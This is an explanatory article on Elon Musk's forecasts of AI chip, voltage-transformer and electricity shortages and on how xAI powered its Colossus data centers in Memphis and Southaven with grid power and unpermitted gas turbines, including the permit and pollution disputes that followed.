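# Elon Musk's forecast of chip, transformer and electricity shortages, and xAI's data centers in Memphis

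## The forecast of 2023 and 2024: chips, then voltage transformers, then electricity

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, the rocket company SpaceX and the AI company xAI, has been forecasting since 2023 that AI would run short of chips, then of voltage transformers, then of electricity. A voltage transformer raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current, and a data center cannot take power from the grid without one. Musk gave the best-known version of the forecast on about 29 February 2024, when he answered questions by remote link at Bosch Connected World, the technology conference of the German engineering company Bosch. Later that year xAI faced a shortage of grid electricity itself when it opened a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before the local grid could supply it.

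At the conference, Musk called the constraints on AI computing "very predictable". He said chips had been short a year earlier and voltage transformers would be next, because utilities deliver power at 100 to 300 kilovolts and it has to be stepped down to about six volts. In 2025, he predicted, "they just can't find enough electricity to run all the chips". He expected electric cars to worsen the shortages, since they need the same equipment and power. New Atlas published the remarks at length in *Elon Musk*, including a joke about needing "transformers to run transformers", which plays on the name of the neural network design behind most language models.

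Musk had said much the same seven months before, when he introduced xAI in a live audio session on Twitter Spaces on Friday 14 July 2023. McBride and Metz (2023) covered the session for Bloomberg in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*. The forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces the company's summary of the session, in which Musk expects a voltage transformer shortage in a year and an electricity shortage in two. The Wall Street Journal's *Elon Musk's Latest Mission* (2023) quoted the line later that month but omitted the transformer shortage, going from an "extreme silicon shortage today" straight to electricity.

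The electricity part is older still, and Musk was arguing for it before he added AI as a reason. In June 2023 he urged utilities at the Edison Electric Institute's conference to raise their demand projections, in remarks about a fully electrified economy (S&P Global, 2023). Tesla sells electric cars, so he had a commercial reason to want more power plants.

Musk gave the third version of the forecast on 8 April 2024, in a conversation with Nicolai Tangen, head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund (Norges Bank Investment Management, *Elon Musk*, 2024). News outlets reported it differently. Benzinga's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, In Interview With Norges Bank CEO* (2024) named voltage transformers and electricity as the constraints. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, noted that chip bottlenecks were easing. The Reuters account in BusinessLIVE, *Musk predicts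 AI will overtake smartest humans in 2025*, reported that chips had been the big constraint so far and that electricity would become crucial "in the next year or two". Musk also said in the interview that a lack of advanced chips was hampering the training of Grok 2, xAI's next model, although in February he had said the chip shortage was a year earlier.

Musk kept the order of the shortages the same in each version of the forecast but changed the dates. In July 2023 he predicted an electricity shortage in two years, which meant mid-2025. In February 2024 he still expected it in 2025, but by April he said it could come as late as spring 2026. In May 2025 he told CNBC (2025) that power generation could become a problem by the middle of 2026. The predicted shortage was then about eleven months closer than it had been at the xAI launch 22 months earlier. He restated the forecast in January 2026,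 again with a date in the near future. He moved the voltage transformer shortage earlier instead. In July 2023 he expected it in a year, but by February 2024 he said "they're running out".

### From the power line to the chip

A GPU is the processor that trains and runs AI models. A GPU cluster is a large number of GPUs, often tens of thousands, connected so they can work on one model at once. Musk told Tangen that Grok 2 took about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs to train and that Grok 3 would need 100,000.

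An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand draw up to 70 megawatts (MW, a million watts), not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. Optimeer, a member of a Tesla owners' forum, estimated in 2023 that the chips use about half the power of the systems that contain them, which would bring the total to 140 MW. With cooling, 150 MW is a reasonable round estimate for such a cluster. The average American nuclear plant has a capacity of about 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW).

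Suppose the 150 MW arrives on a high-voltage line at 161 kilovolts (kV). The line ends at a substation, where voltage transformers and switches connect a large customer to the grid. Large voltage transformers there lower the voltage to about 13.8 kV, and smaller ones beside the building lower it again to about 415 volts. Power supplies in the racks then convert the power to direct current at around 50 volts, and regulators next to each chip reduce that to about one volt. These last two steps use small electronic converters. Musk was talking about a shortage of the heavy voltage transformers used in the earlier steps.

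Why bother with all these steps? Because for a given amount of power, a lower voltage means a higher current. In a three-phase supply, the kind that all large customers use, the current in each conductor is

I = P / (√3 × V)

if voltage and current rise and fall together (a "power factor" of one). For 150 MW at 161 kV that gives 150,000,000 / (1.732 × 161,000), or about 540 amperes, which an ordinary overhead line can carry. At 415 volts the same power needs about 209,000 amperes. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the same wire would waste about 150,000 times as much power at 415 volts as at 161 kV. It would melt long before that.

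So engineers keep the voltage high for as long as they can and lower it only where the power splits up. Sixty voltage transformers of 2.5 MW each would divide the 209,000 amperes into currents of about 3,500 amperes, each flowing over a few meters. A big data center therefore needs a few very large voltage transformers and dozens of smaller ones. It may need twice as many, because most insurers and utilities want a full backup set for critical projects, according to Sloan (2024) in *Electrical transformers could be a giant bottleneck waiting for the AI industry*.

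### A constraint that moves

Suppose a company owns enough GPUs to use 150 MW, has voltage transformers for 100 MW, and has a utility contract for 120 MW. It can run only 100 MW of GPUs, so buying more GPUs would not help. Installing another 50 MW of voltage transformers would raise the total to 120 MW, the limit of its utility contract. The input with the smallest capacity determines how much the company can run. This input is the binding constraint, which Musk calls the "limiting factor".

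The forecast is a claim about growth rates. Chip output can multiply within a year or two, but the factories that make voltage transformers can't increase production that fast. An executive at Hitachi Energy, one of the big makers, said in pv magazine's *Global energy transition hits a hardware bottleneck* (2026) that the machinery for a new production line can take two to four years to arrive. Many units are also one-off designs, new engineers need training, and the special steel for the cores is hard to get.

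Power plants and lines take even longer to build. American electricity demand had grown by about 1% a year for two decades, according to a Deloitte figure cited by The Wall Street Journal, and utilities had organized themselves around that slow growth. At a conference of the Californian utility PG&E in July 2023, Musk acknowledged to executives that long projects are fine when demand is static. But he expected American consumption to triple by around 2045. PG&E expected demand for its own electricity to grow 70% over 20 years, and the consultancy McKinsey expected national demand to double by 2050. Musk's forecast implies growth of roughly 5% a year, and the other two imply a bit under 3%. The difference matters a great deal to a utility but hardly affects this argument, because all three rates are tiny next to the growth of AI computing. If the supply of chips multiplies while the supply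 of equipment and power grows slowly, chips must at some point stop being the main constraint.

The three numbers apply to a particular site in a particular month, and the argument specifies neither. Two data centers in Santa Clara, California, may stand empty for years waiting for electricity, Fortune (2026) reported, while other sites take all the GPUs they can get. In Memphis, the utility was still working on xAI's initial power requests when the company announced an expansion, according to Mathews (2025). The shortage a company notices also depends on whether it owns or rents its machines. In April 2024, xAI did much of its training on machines rented from the cloud company Oracle, Data Center Dynamics reported. A company that rents machines is affected by a shortage of GPUs, but the substation is its provider's responsibility. That may be why Musk could call chips last year's shortage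 in February and still complain about them in April.

Musk also never said clearly whether he meant a shortage of energy or of connected power, which makes the forecast harder to score. New Atlas took him to mean that the developed world's lights would start flickering in 2025. Optimeer read the July 2023 version in a similar way and did not believe there would be a shortage, because Tesla's computing target at the time would need roughly 220 MW, or 1.9 terawatt-hours a year. That is about a two-thousandth of the roughly 4,000 terawatt-hours the United States uses annually. This is a sound objection to a national shortage of energy, but a single site that needs 220 MW may still be unable to get it. Before a utility supplies a new customer of that size, it has to study the effect on the grid, sign an agreement and build the lines and the substation. This process, called interconnection, can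 take years even where there is plenty of generating capacity. Musk's actual words, about not finding enough electricity to run all the chips, fit this local kind of shortage better than a nationwide one.

### Did AI computing grow tenfold every six months?

Musk said at the Bosch conference that the AI computing power coming online "appears to be increasing by a factor of 10 every six months". That is a hundredfold increase a year, or a doubling every 55 days. He added that this rate obviously couldn't last.

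AI computing power was not growing anywhere near a hundredfold a year. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power of all the AI chips sold in each quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that this quantity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, as Nvidia's H100 met the surge in demand that followed ChatGPT. The sixfold figure is the fair comparison, because 2023 was the year just before Musk spoke.

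Epoch AI counts chips when they are sold, whereas Musk spoke of computing "coming online", which happens only once somebody has plugged the chips in. But if a power shortage had been delaying the use of chips, the computing coming online would have lagged behind sales, which makes Musk's number harder to defend. Other measures don't support it either. Epoch AI also tracks the total stock of AI computing, including old chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers only the largest clusters.

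| What grows | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing "coming online" (Musk, February 2024) | 100-fold | 1.8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, 2023 (Epoch AI) | about 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| The same, since 2024 (Juniewicz and You) | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total stock of AI computing, since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Performance of the leading AI supercomputers (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | about 2.5-fold | 9 months |

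Even Musk's clusters grew more slowly than that. The number of GPUs required rose fivefold in one model generation, from 20,000 for Grok 2 to 100,000 for Grok 3.

Musk's overestimate of computing growth makes his dates much less reliable, but it doesn't undermine his order of events, since even 2.5-fold annual growth would far outpace any maker of electrical equipment. If AI computing could grow only tenfold from today's level, it would reach that limit in six months at Musk's rate of a hundredfold a year, about 15 months at sixfold, and two and a half years at 2.5-fold. Demand for voltage transformers and power plants also depends on power use, which grows more slowly than computing because each generation of chips does more with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025 and got about four times the computing each year. Assuming hundredfold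 annual growth therefore puts the shortage too early, and Musk did repeatedly push back his date for the electricity shortage.

### Voltage transformer supply in early 2024

Of the three predicted shortages, the transformer shortage had the most evidence behind it at the time. Two days before the Bosch remarks, Sloan reported waits of up to four years for new transformers in the United States and prices some 70% higher than in January 2020. Average waits were shorter, at 120 to 130 weeks for large units in the last quarter of 2023, up from 30 to 60 weeks before the pandemic, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that Power Magazine published. In June 2024 a draft report from a federal advisory council, NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), put the rise in prices since the start of the pandemic at 80% and listed data centers among the causes.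 The manufacturers' trade association, NEMA (2024), still reported an average wait of 120 weeks that September.

Smaller transformers were also scarce. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, found that utilities were waiting up to two years for distribution transformers, the type that serves ordinary customers. That was four times as long as before 2022, and utilities reported prices four to nine times higher than three years earlier. According to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*, waits grew to about 75 weeks for pad-mounted transformers, which sit in ground-level cabinets, but had begun to ease for pole-top transformers because utilities had stockpiled them.

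Transformer makers also had good reason to expand slowly. Sloan wrote that they had expanded for the housing boom before 2008, lost heavily when it collapsed, and had just watched chipmakers invest in new capacity only to see demand dry up. American factories could meet only about 20% of domestic demand, and the federal aid that the Biden administration had authorized in 2022 had so far produced no results. Benjamin Boucher, an analyst at Wood Mackenzie, expected the shortage to get worse without considerable investment. In May 2026, pv magazine USA (2026) was still reporting waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

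Musk was right that voltage transformers were scarce, but buyers already faced a shortage in July 2023, when he told the xAI audience that one was a year away. Lead times rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. Solar and wind farms, batteries and aging grids had caused much of the shortage. By October 2023 Kevin Shang, another Wood Mackenzie analyst, was calling voltage transformers the new bottleneck for battery storage, according to pv magazine's *Transformer shortages* (2023). Musk added the claim that AI would be the next to run short of them. Long waits and high prices make that plausible, but they don't show that GPUs sat idle in early 2024 for lack of a voltage transformer. Grok 2, the one AI project Musk described in detail that spring, was waiting for chips.

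Edward Wilford, an analyst at the consultancy Omdia, told Sloan that he wasn't worried about the queue because companies would find other ways to get power. He mentioned small nuclear reactors in data centers, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which had leased an entire offshore wind farm. A company in a hurry can also put gas turbines next to its data center. These turbines commonly generate at around 13.8 kV, so the company doesn't need the largest voltage transformers or have to wait for a high-voltage connection, but it still needs the smaller transformers that feed the racks.

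## Colossus 1 in Memphis, 2024 to 2025: a fast build, gas turbines and a county permit

xAI was in that kind of hurry in the spring of 2024. It wanted 100,000 H100s in one place to train Grok 3, and the first estimate Musk got for a new data center was 18 to 24 months. So the company looked for an empty building, and in March 2024 it settled on a factory in southwest Memphis that the appliance maker Electrolux had left four years earlier. The Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, announced the project on 5 June. By then local officials had been negotiating with xAI behind closed doors for months, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by a nonprofit law firm that represents the project's opponents. The factory became Colossus 1, and Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of its computing capacity.

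### What the 122 days cover

On 2 September 2024 Musk posted that xAI had brought the 100,000 H100s online over the weekend, and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish". He didn't say what counted as the start. If the 122 days ended that weekend, they began in the first days of May, although Fortune (2024) wrote that xAI had picked the site only in June. They may instead have ended on 22 July, when Musk celebrated the start of training, at "~4:20am local time", in a post that Converge Digest's *xAI Activates ‘Project Colossus’ in Memphis with 100K H100 GPUs* (2024) reprinted. In that case they began on 22 March, and March is the month in which xAI chose the factory. The longest count, from late March to early September, is about 160 days, still less than a third of the shortest estimate for a new building.

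Nvidia gives the same 122 days and adds that training began 19 days after the first rack rolled onto the floor, which would put the first rack's arrival at around 3 July. Tom's Hardware compared the 19 days with the four years that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says such a system usually takes. The comparison isn't fair, because the 19 days leave out finding a site, fitting out the building and arranging the power, and training can begin long before the last rack is installed.

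xAI's website also claims 92 days for doubling the cluster to 200,000 GPUs. Counted from early September, those days end in early December 2024, yet Mathews still put the site at 100,000 GPUs in January 2025. Either the clock started later or the news hadn't got out. By September 2025 the cluster had roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s (a later version with more memory) and about 30,000 of the newer GB200s, according to Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*.

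All the build times come from xAI or from companies that sold it equipment. The server maker Supermicro sponsored even Kennedy's detailed tour of the building, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*. But the opponents say the first turbines were on the site in June 2024, which is consistent with the reported timeline.

Using an existing building probably saved xAI the most time. The surrounding industrial park already had a 16-inch gas main, a 20-inch water main and an electric substation, according to the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW, 2025). A competitor could do the same if it found a huge empty factory beside a gas main, but such sites are rare.

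xAI also did several jobs at once that builders often do one after another. It had at least 16 turbines on the site by 12 June, according to a letter to Musk from the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, Pallone (2026). That was three weeks before the first rack came, and the utility was still enlarging the old substation. Any builder can overlap work like this if it can afford the risk that one late part leaves billions of dollars of chips idle.

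Other companies would find it harder to copy the way xAI got its chips. The cluster needed nearly 1,600 racks, based on next BIG future's figure of 64 GPUs per rack. Fortune reported that Musk had diverted some of the chips from Tesla's supply, and few other buyers control a second company with its own orders at Nvidia.

### Grid power for a third of the GPUs

The old substation could give xAI 8 MW immediately and 50 MW by 1 August 2024, according to MLGW's *Community Q&A on xAI* (2024), a set of slides for a public meeting. xAI wanted 150 MW for its 100,000 GPUs. That works out at 1.5 kilowatts per GPU, and the total is slightly below the 155 MW that experts estimated, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate the grid could run

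50,000 kW / 1.5 kW per GPU ≈ 33,000 GPUs.

The original 8 MW would have run about 5,300 GPUs. When Musk declared the cluster online in September, the GPUs were installed and connected, but the grid could power only a third of them at full load.

Gas turbines had to supply the rest. By late August xAI had installed four 16 MW turbines and at least 14 smaller ones of reportedly 2.5 MW each, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's letter to the county, *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits* (2024). Together they could generate 99 MW. The grid's 50 MW brought the total to 149 MW, almost exactly what 100,000 GPUs need. That left very little margin for a breakdown, so the cluster may not have run at full power in its first weeks.

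A gas turbine works like a jet engine. It compresses air, burns natural gas in it, and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which spin the compressor and a generator. Trailer-mounted units arrive with all of this assembled, and a crew then connects a gas pipe and a power cable, so a site can have electricity within weeks.

But these turbines waste a lot of fuel. The 16 MW model burns 9,630 British thermal units (Btu) of gas per kilowatt-hour, according to its data sheet. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so the turbine turns about 35% of the fuel's energy into electricity and loses most of the rest as hot exhaust. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal company that generates the region's electricity, has a gas plant in the same industrial park. That plant gets more electricity from the same amount of gas because it uses its exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine.

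AI training is also a difficult load for a turbine. Tens of thousands of GPUs calculate in step and then pause together to exchange results or save a copy of the model, and each pause can change the site's power draw by tens of megawatts, according to SemiAnalysis. Tesla's *Megapack at Data Centers* (2025) quotes Musk as saying that the swings in Memphis were 10 to 20 MW several times a second. A turbine has a heavy rotor and a fuel valve that takes time to respond, so a sudden increase in load slows it down and lowers the frequency of its current. Engineers training Meta's Llama models kept the load steady by giving the GPUs dummy calculations during the pauses, but this wastes electricity.

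xAI bought Megapacks instead, container-sized batteries made by Tesla. The generators charge the batteries at a steady rate and the batteries feed the GPUs, according to next BIG future. The amount of energy involved is tiny. A swing of 20 MW that lasts a fifth of a second comes to 4 megajoules, or 1.1 kilowatt-hours, less than 2% of what an electric car's battery holds. The batteries help because their electronics can switch from charging to discharging within milliseconds. They can also keep the GPUs running through a short outage, and data center operators would want them for that anyway.

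*xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35* (Owen, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 CNBC report that the swings had damaged the gas turbines and forced xAI to give up a plan to run without the grid. The damage is plausible, but the abandoned plan is less so, because WREG, a Memphis television station, had reported in the summer of 2024 that xAI intended to build a 150 MW substation by 2025.

That substation took much longer than the data center. LPM (2024) reported that TVA's board approved the 150 MW in November 2024, after xAI agreed to install Megapacks and show that it could cut its consumption on 30 minutes' notice. MLGW expected requests for such cuts only a few times a year, for two to four hours each. In January 2025 the supply still wasn't connected, and MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, told the city council that the limit was "a physics problem, not a political problem". By 5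 May 2025 xAI was getting its 150 MW, 142 from the new substation and 8 from the old one. MLGW says xAI paid for the new substation, although McGowen had told the council that xAI would get about $24 million back through a monthly allowance.

| Date | GPUs | Power needed at 1.5 kW each | Grid supply | Gas turbines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2024 | first racks | unknown | 8 MW | at least 16 (105 MW) |
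| September 2024 | 100,000 | 150 MW | 50 MW | at least 18 (about 100 MW) |
| April 2025 | about 200,000 | 300 MW | 50 to 150 MW | 35 (422 MW) |
| September 2025 | about 230,000 | about 345 MW | 150 MW, with 150 MW more planned by December | 15 with a permit |

Grid power for the first 100,000 GPUs therefore came about eight months after the GPUs. MLGW expected to supply the second 100,000 by December 2025, a year after the date implied by xAI's 92 days. So Musk's own company faced an electricity shortage in 2024, a year earlier than he had predicted.

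The new substation was working about 11 months after the project was announced, at a time when the average wait for a large voltage transformer was 120 weeks. The buyers must have found units in stock or moved up a waiting list. In its account of the work, MLGW lists engineering studies, line upgrades, construction and a TVA board vote, but doesn't mention a wait for equipment.

### Turbines without permits

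The turbines began running without air permits. On 1 August 2024 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues the permits, told the Southern Environmental Law Center that it had none on file for the site. Later that month the department said temporary turbines didn't need a permit, according to The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. A source close to xAI told the newspaper that the company could run the turbines for 364 days.

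In its letter of 26 August, the law center argued that no such exemption applied. It guessed that the 364 days came from the rules for "nonroad engines" in the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. A portable engine that stays at a site for less than a year can count as a nonroad engine, which doesn't need a permit. But the definition excludes any engine that is subject to federal emission standards for new stationary equipment. Those standards cover turbines that burn more than 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, including ones on trailers. Each of the 16 MW turbines burns about 155 million, so the argument is strong for them. It was weaker for the smaller machines at the time, because nobody outside xAI had confirmed their make and the law center had to estimate their fuel use, at 25 million Btu an hour.

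xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025. On 9 April the law center had the site photographed from the air and counted 35. Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 were running, so the law center sent up a thermal camera on 24 April, and its images showed heat from more than 30. Hundreds of people came to the county's hearing the next day, and every speaker opposed the permit.

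The number of GPUs helps explain the number of turbines. At full load, 200,000 GPUs need about 300 MW, so the turbines had to supply at least 150 MW even with the new substation, and as much as 250 MW without it. The remaining turbine capacity would have covered repairs and breakdowns. Running only 15 turbines would have left little spare capacity.

In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave xAI formal notice that it intended to sue. Fortune (2025) reported that officials still relied on the 364-day exemption. Patrick Anderson of the law center replied that no such exemption existed and that the 364 days were over in any case. They were over, as 370 days had passed since 12 June 2024. xAI said it took its commitment to the community and the environment seriously.

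The county granted a permit for 15 turbines on 2 July, valid until 2 January 2027, according to *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025). The permit required a system that sprays ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, which turns most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water, Tri-State Defender reported. *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* (Wittenberg, 2025) reported that none of the turbines previously had pollution controls. *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (Southern Environmental Law Center, 2025) reported that a satellite image from the day before the decision still showed at least 24 turbines on the site.

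xAI promised that the controls would make the facility the "lowest emitting of its kind in the country", WREG reported. The Greater Memphis Chamber welcomed the permit and described the turbines as "secondary emergency backup". But the permit xAI had applied for would let the turbines run around the clock, and in July 2025 the grid supplied only about half of the power the GPUs needed at full load.

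### Smog and asthma in South Memphis

The data center is near Boxtown and other predominantly Black neighborhoods of South Memphis, where asthma rates are high and the cancer risk is four times the national average, according to the law center. Residents objected to another source of pollution. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which react in sunlight to form ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and the Memphis area had already exceeded the federal ozone limit in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Turbines also emit formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The high rates of illness predate the turbines, so they explain residents' worry but aren't evidence of how the turbines affected anyone's health.

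Estimates of the turbines' pollution vary widely. In August 2024 the law center calculated that the first 18 turbines could emit about 130 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would make them the county's ninth-largest source. Pallone's letter cites a later law center estimate that 16 turbines could emit hundreds of tons a year and ranked third. For all 35 turbines, the law center estimated potential emissions of 1,200 to 2,000 tons a year. These figures were calculated from permit documents and manufacturers' data, not measured at the exhaust.

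Measurements of the surrounding air are also inconclusive. A study based on NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, rose by 3% after xAI arrived, according to the law center's timeline. The Memphis Flyer reported that a study for the city found no dangerous pollutants in Boxtown, Whitehaven or Downtown, and that xAI's lawyers said public monitoring data showed the air getting better. But weather, traffic, or the power plant and steel mill in the same industrial park could easily account for a 3% change. A clean reading in Boxtown is weak evidence about smog, because ozone takes hours to form and the wind carries it away in the meantime. The permit introduced monitoring for the 15 turbines that stayed, but the other 20 were removed without any.

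Supporters of the project talked more about money, jobs and water. The head of the local workforce board praised xAI for its work on job training. In August 2025 the city council voted to give a quarter of the tax revenue from xAI's facilities to the neighborhoods closest to them. xAI also offered to build an $80 million plant to recycle 13 million gallons of wastewater a day for use by xAI, TVA and a steelworks, which would reduce demand on the aquifer that Memphis drinks from. In April 2026 it put the plant on hold to finish Colossus 2, and according to Pallone, the mayor has since said construction may not resume until March 2027.

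### The appeal

The NAACP and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit on 16 July 2025 and also challenged the county's decisions on the unpermitted turbines, according to the NAACP (2025). Tennessee Lookout (2025) reported that under the county's air code, the appeal put the permit on hold until the Air Pollution Control Board ruled. The appeal doesn't seem to have stopped xAI from running turbines. In a response published by WREG, xAI said it had taken all the temporary turbines out of service and was running only the ones the permit allowed.

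The board heard the appeal for seven hours on 15 December. xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud", and the county's lawyer said that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had told the health department in several discussions that the turbines needed no permit, according to Tri-State Defender. The board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot because the temporary turbines were gone, so it never decided whether xAI had needed permits for them. This was a very good result for a company in a hurry, because xAI had run its turbines for about a year, until the grid could take over part of the load, and had then removed the disputed ones before anyone ruled on them.

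Less than a month later, the EPA contradicted the county in a January 2026 rule, writing that it had always treated combustion turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable". This is close to what the law center had argued in August 2024, and it seems to conflict with what the county's lawyer said the agency had told the health department. The rule came too late to affect Colossus 1. By then xAI was running unpermitted turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the NAACP has sued it in federal court. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, announced in October 2026 that the judge had refused to dismiss the case.

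## Colossus 2 and the Southaven power plant, 2025 to 2026

xAI bought the building for its second data center on 7 March 2025, when it was still adding unpermitted turbines at the first. Colossus 2 occupies a warehouse in Whitehaven, a neighborhood at the southern edge of Memphis. Most of its electricity comes from a gas plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Within a year and a half it had become one of the largest AI data centers in the world, and the plant had 69 temporary gas turbines that xAI had installed without air permits.

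### Six months to 200 MW of cooling

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the site had 119 air-cooled chillers by 22 August 2025. They estimated the chillers' capacity at about 200 MW, enough for roughly 110,000 GB200s. They also wrote that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. They were presumably referring to the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Crusoe built for Oracle and OpenAI.

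The six months end with the installation of cooling equipment. Chillers remove heat from the chips, so a site with 200 MW of cooling could run about 200 MW of GPUs if it also had the GPUs and the power. Colossus 2 didn't have that much power in August 2025. On 18 August a consultant told Mississippi's environmental regulator that three turbines were on the site, according to emails attached to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit over the plant. Each could generate 13 MW, or 39 MW in all. On 31 October a thermal camera showed at least nine turbines running, which could generate about 160 MW together. So xAI needed closer to eight months to get near 200 MW of working generation. That is still much less than 15 months, and Abilene may have had a similar gap between cooling and power.

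xAI also started with a finished warehouse, whereas Crusoe put up new buildings. This probably saved some months, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because xAI has since built new structures just as quickly. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, reported that a new building at Colossus 2 took about five months to construct. They expected another, just over the state line, to take four.

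### Why the power plant is in Mississippi

After the dispute over the turbines at Colossus 1, the Greater Memphis Chamber announced in May 2025 that no turbines for Colossus 2 would be located in Memphis. Two months later, xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. In a February 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk said the company had gone across the border because of permit trouble in Tennessee.

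Mississippi responded to xAI faster than Shelby County had. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, wrote to the state regulator about the turbines on 25 July 2025. The regulator replied four days later that the turbines didn't need permits, and the first three were on the site by 1 August. In Shelby County, xAI had waited about six months for a decision on its permit application.

The local grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule either, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. In August 2026 the Memphis utility was still supplying less than 160 MW to xAI's two Memphis sites combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Colossus 1 had been getting 150 MW since May 2025. The utility had planned to give it another 150 MW by December 2025, so the second 150 MW seems to have been delayed by at least eight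 months.

xAI connected the plant to the data center with medium-voltage lines. Over such a short distance, it didn't have to raise the power to the high voltages that utilities use for long lines. It still needed voltage transformers, though, and the NAACP counted at least ten of them between the rows of turbines.

### Musk's sizing rule

How much generation does a data center like this need? Musk said in the February interview that every 110,000 GB300s require about 300 MW, according to tmfnk's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a written summary of the conversation. That is

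300,000 kW / 110,000 GPUs ≈ 2.7 kW per GPU.

The total includes 40% extra for cooling on the hottest days in Memphis and another 20 to 25% so that crews can take generators out of service for maintenance. Dividing by both allowances gives

2.73 kW / (1.40 × 1.20) ≈ 1.62 kW

with the smaller maintenance reserve, and 1.56 kW with the larger. A GB300 therefore uses about 1.6 kW together with its share of the ordinary processors, storage and network equipment.

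A data center off the grid has to own or rent spare generating capacity to cover maintenance, while utilities share their spare power plants among millions of customers. With a 25% reserve, a site that needs 240 MW at its peak has to install 300 MW.

Early in 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, and xAI advertised it as having 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the GB200 and GB300. By Musk's own rule, that many GPUs need 1,500 MW of generation. The Southaven plant had 27 turbines at the time, with a capacity of 495 MW, enough for about 180,000 GPUs. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI's researchers found only about 350 MW of cooling on a satellite image, so Musk's figure was about three times too high.

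The site has since grown to nearly that size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 946 MW of IT power, which is the power its computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. That made it the largest operating AI data center in September 2026. By 6 November Epoch AI ranked it second, behind the 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic and ahead of Abilene at 824 MW.

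These rankings aren't very firm. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Colossus 2 means about 680 to 1,320 MW. Colossus 2 still had the most computing power in November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. It had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s and had cost an estimated $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). The same paper projects that it will grow to 1,531 MW in early 2027.

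By Musk's rule, 946 MW of IT power requires roughly 1,600 MW of generation, and the Southaven plant had about 1,775 MW in July. Epoch AI estimates IT power largely from cooling equipment, while the turbine count comes from state regulators, so the close match makes both numbers more believable.

### From three turbines to 69

The number of turbines in Southaven changed so quickly that a count means little without its date.

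| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Potential nitrogen oxides per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | 39 MW | no estimate |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | about 360 MW | no estimate |
| January to April 2026 | at least 27 | at least 495 MW | about 1,700 tons |
| Early May 2026 | at least 33 | no estimate | no estimate |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW | over 5,000 tons (estimated in October) |

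The capacity for October 2025 is based on the NAACP's rating for each model. The consultant put the total for the same 18 machines higher, at 400.5 MW. The count for May adds the six large turbines that the NAACP's lawyers described in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. Gaffney reported that the 69 turbines in July were more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged.

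Between April and July xAI apparently added nearly 1,300 MW, more than the capacity of an average American nuclear reactor. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that Solaris, which rents xAI many of its turbines, expected to have just over 1,100 MW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, a total that xAI passed almost a year early.

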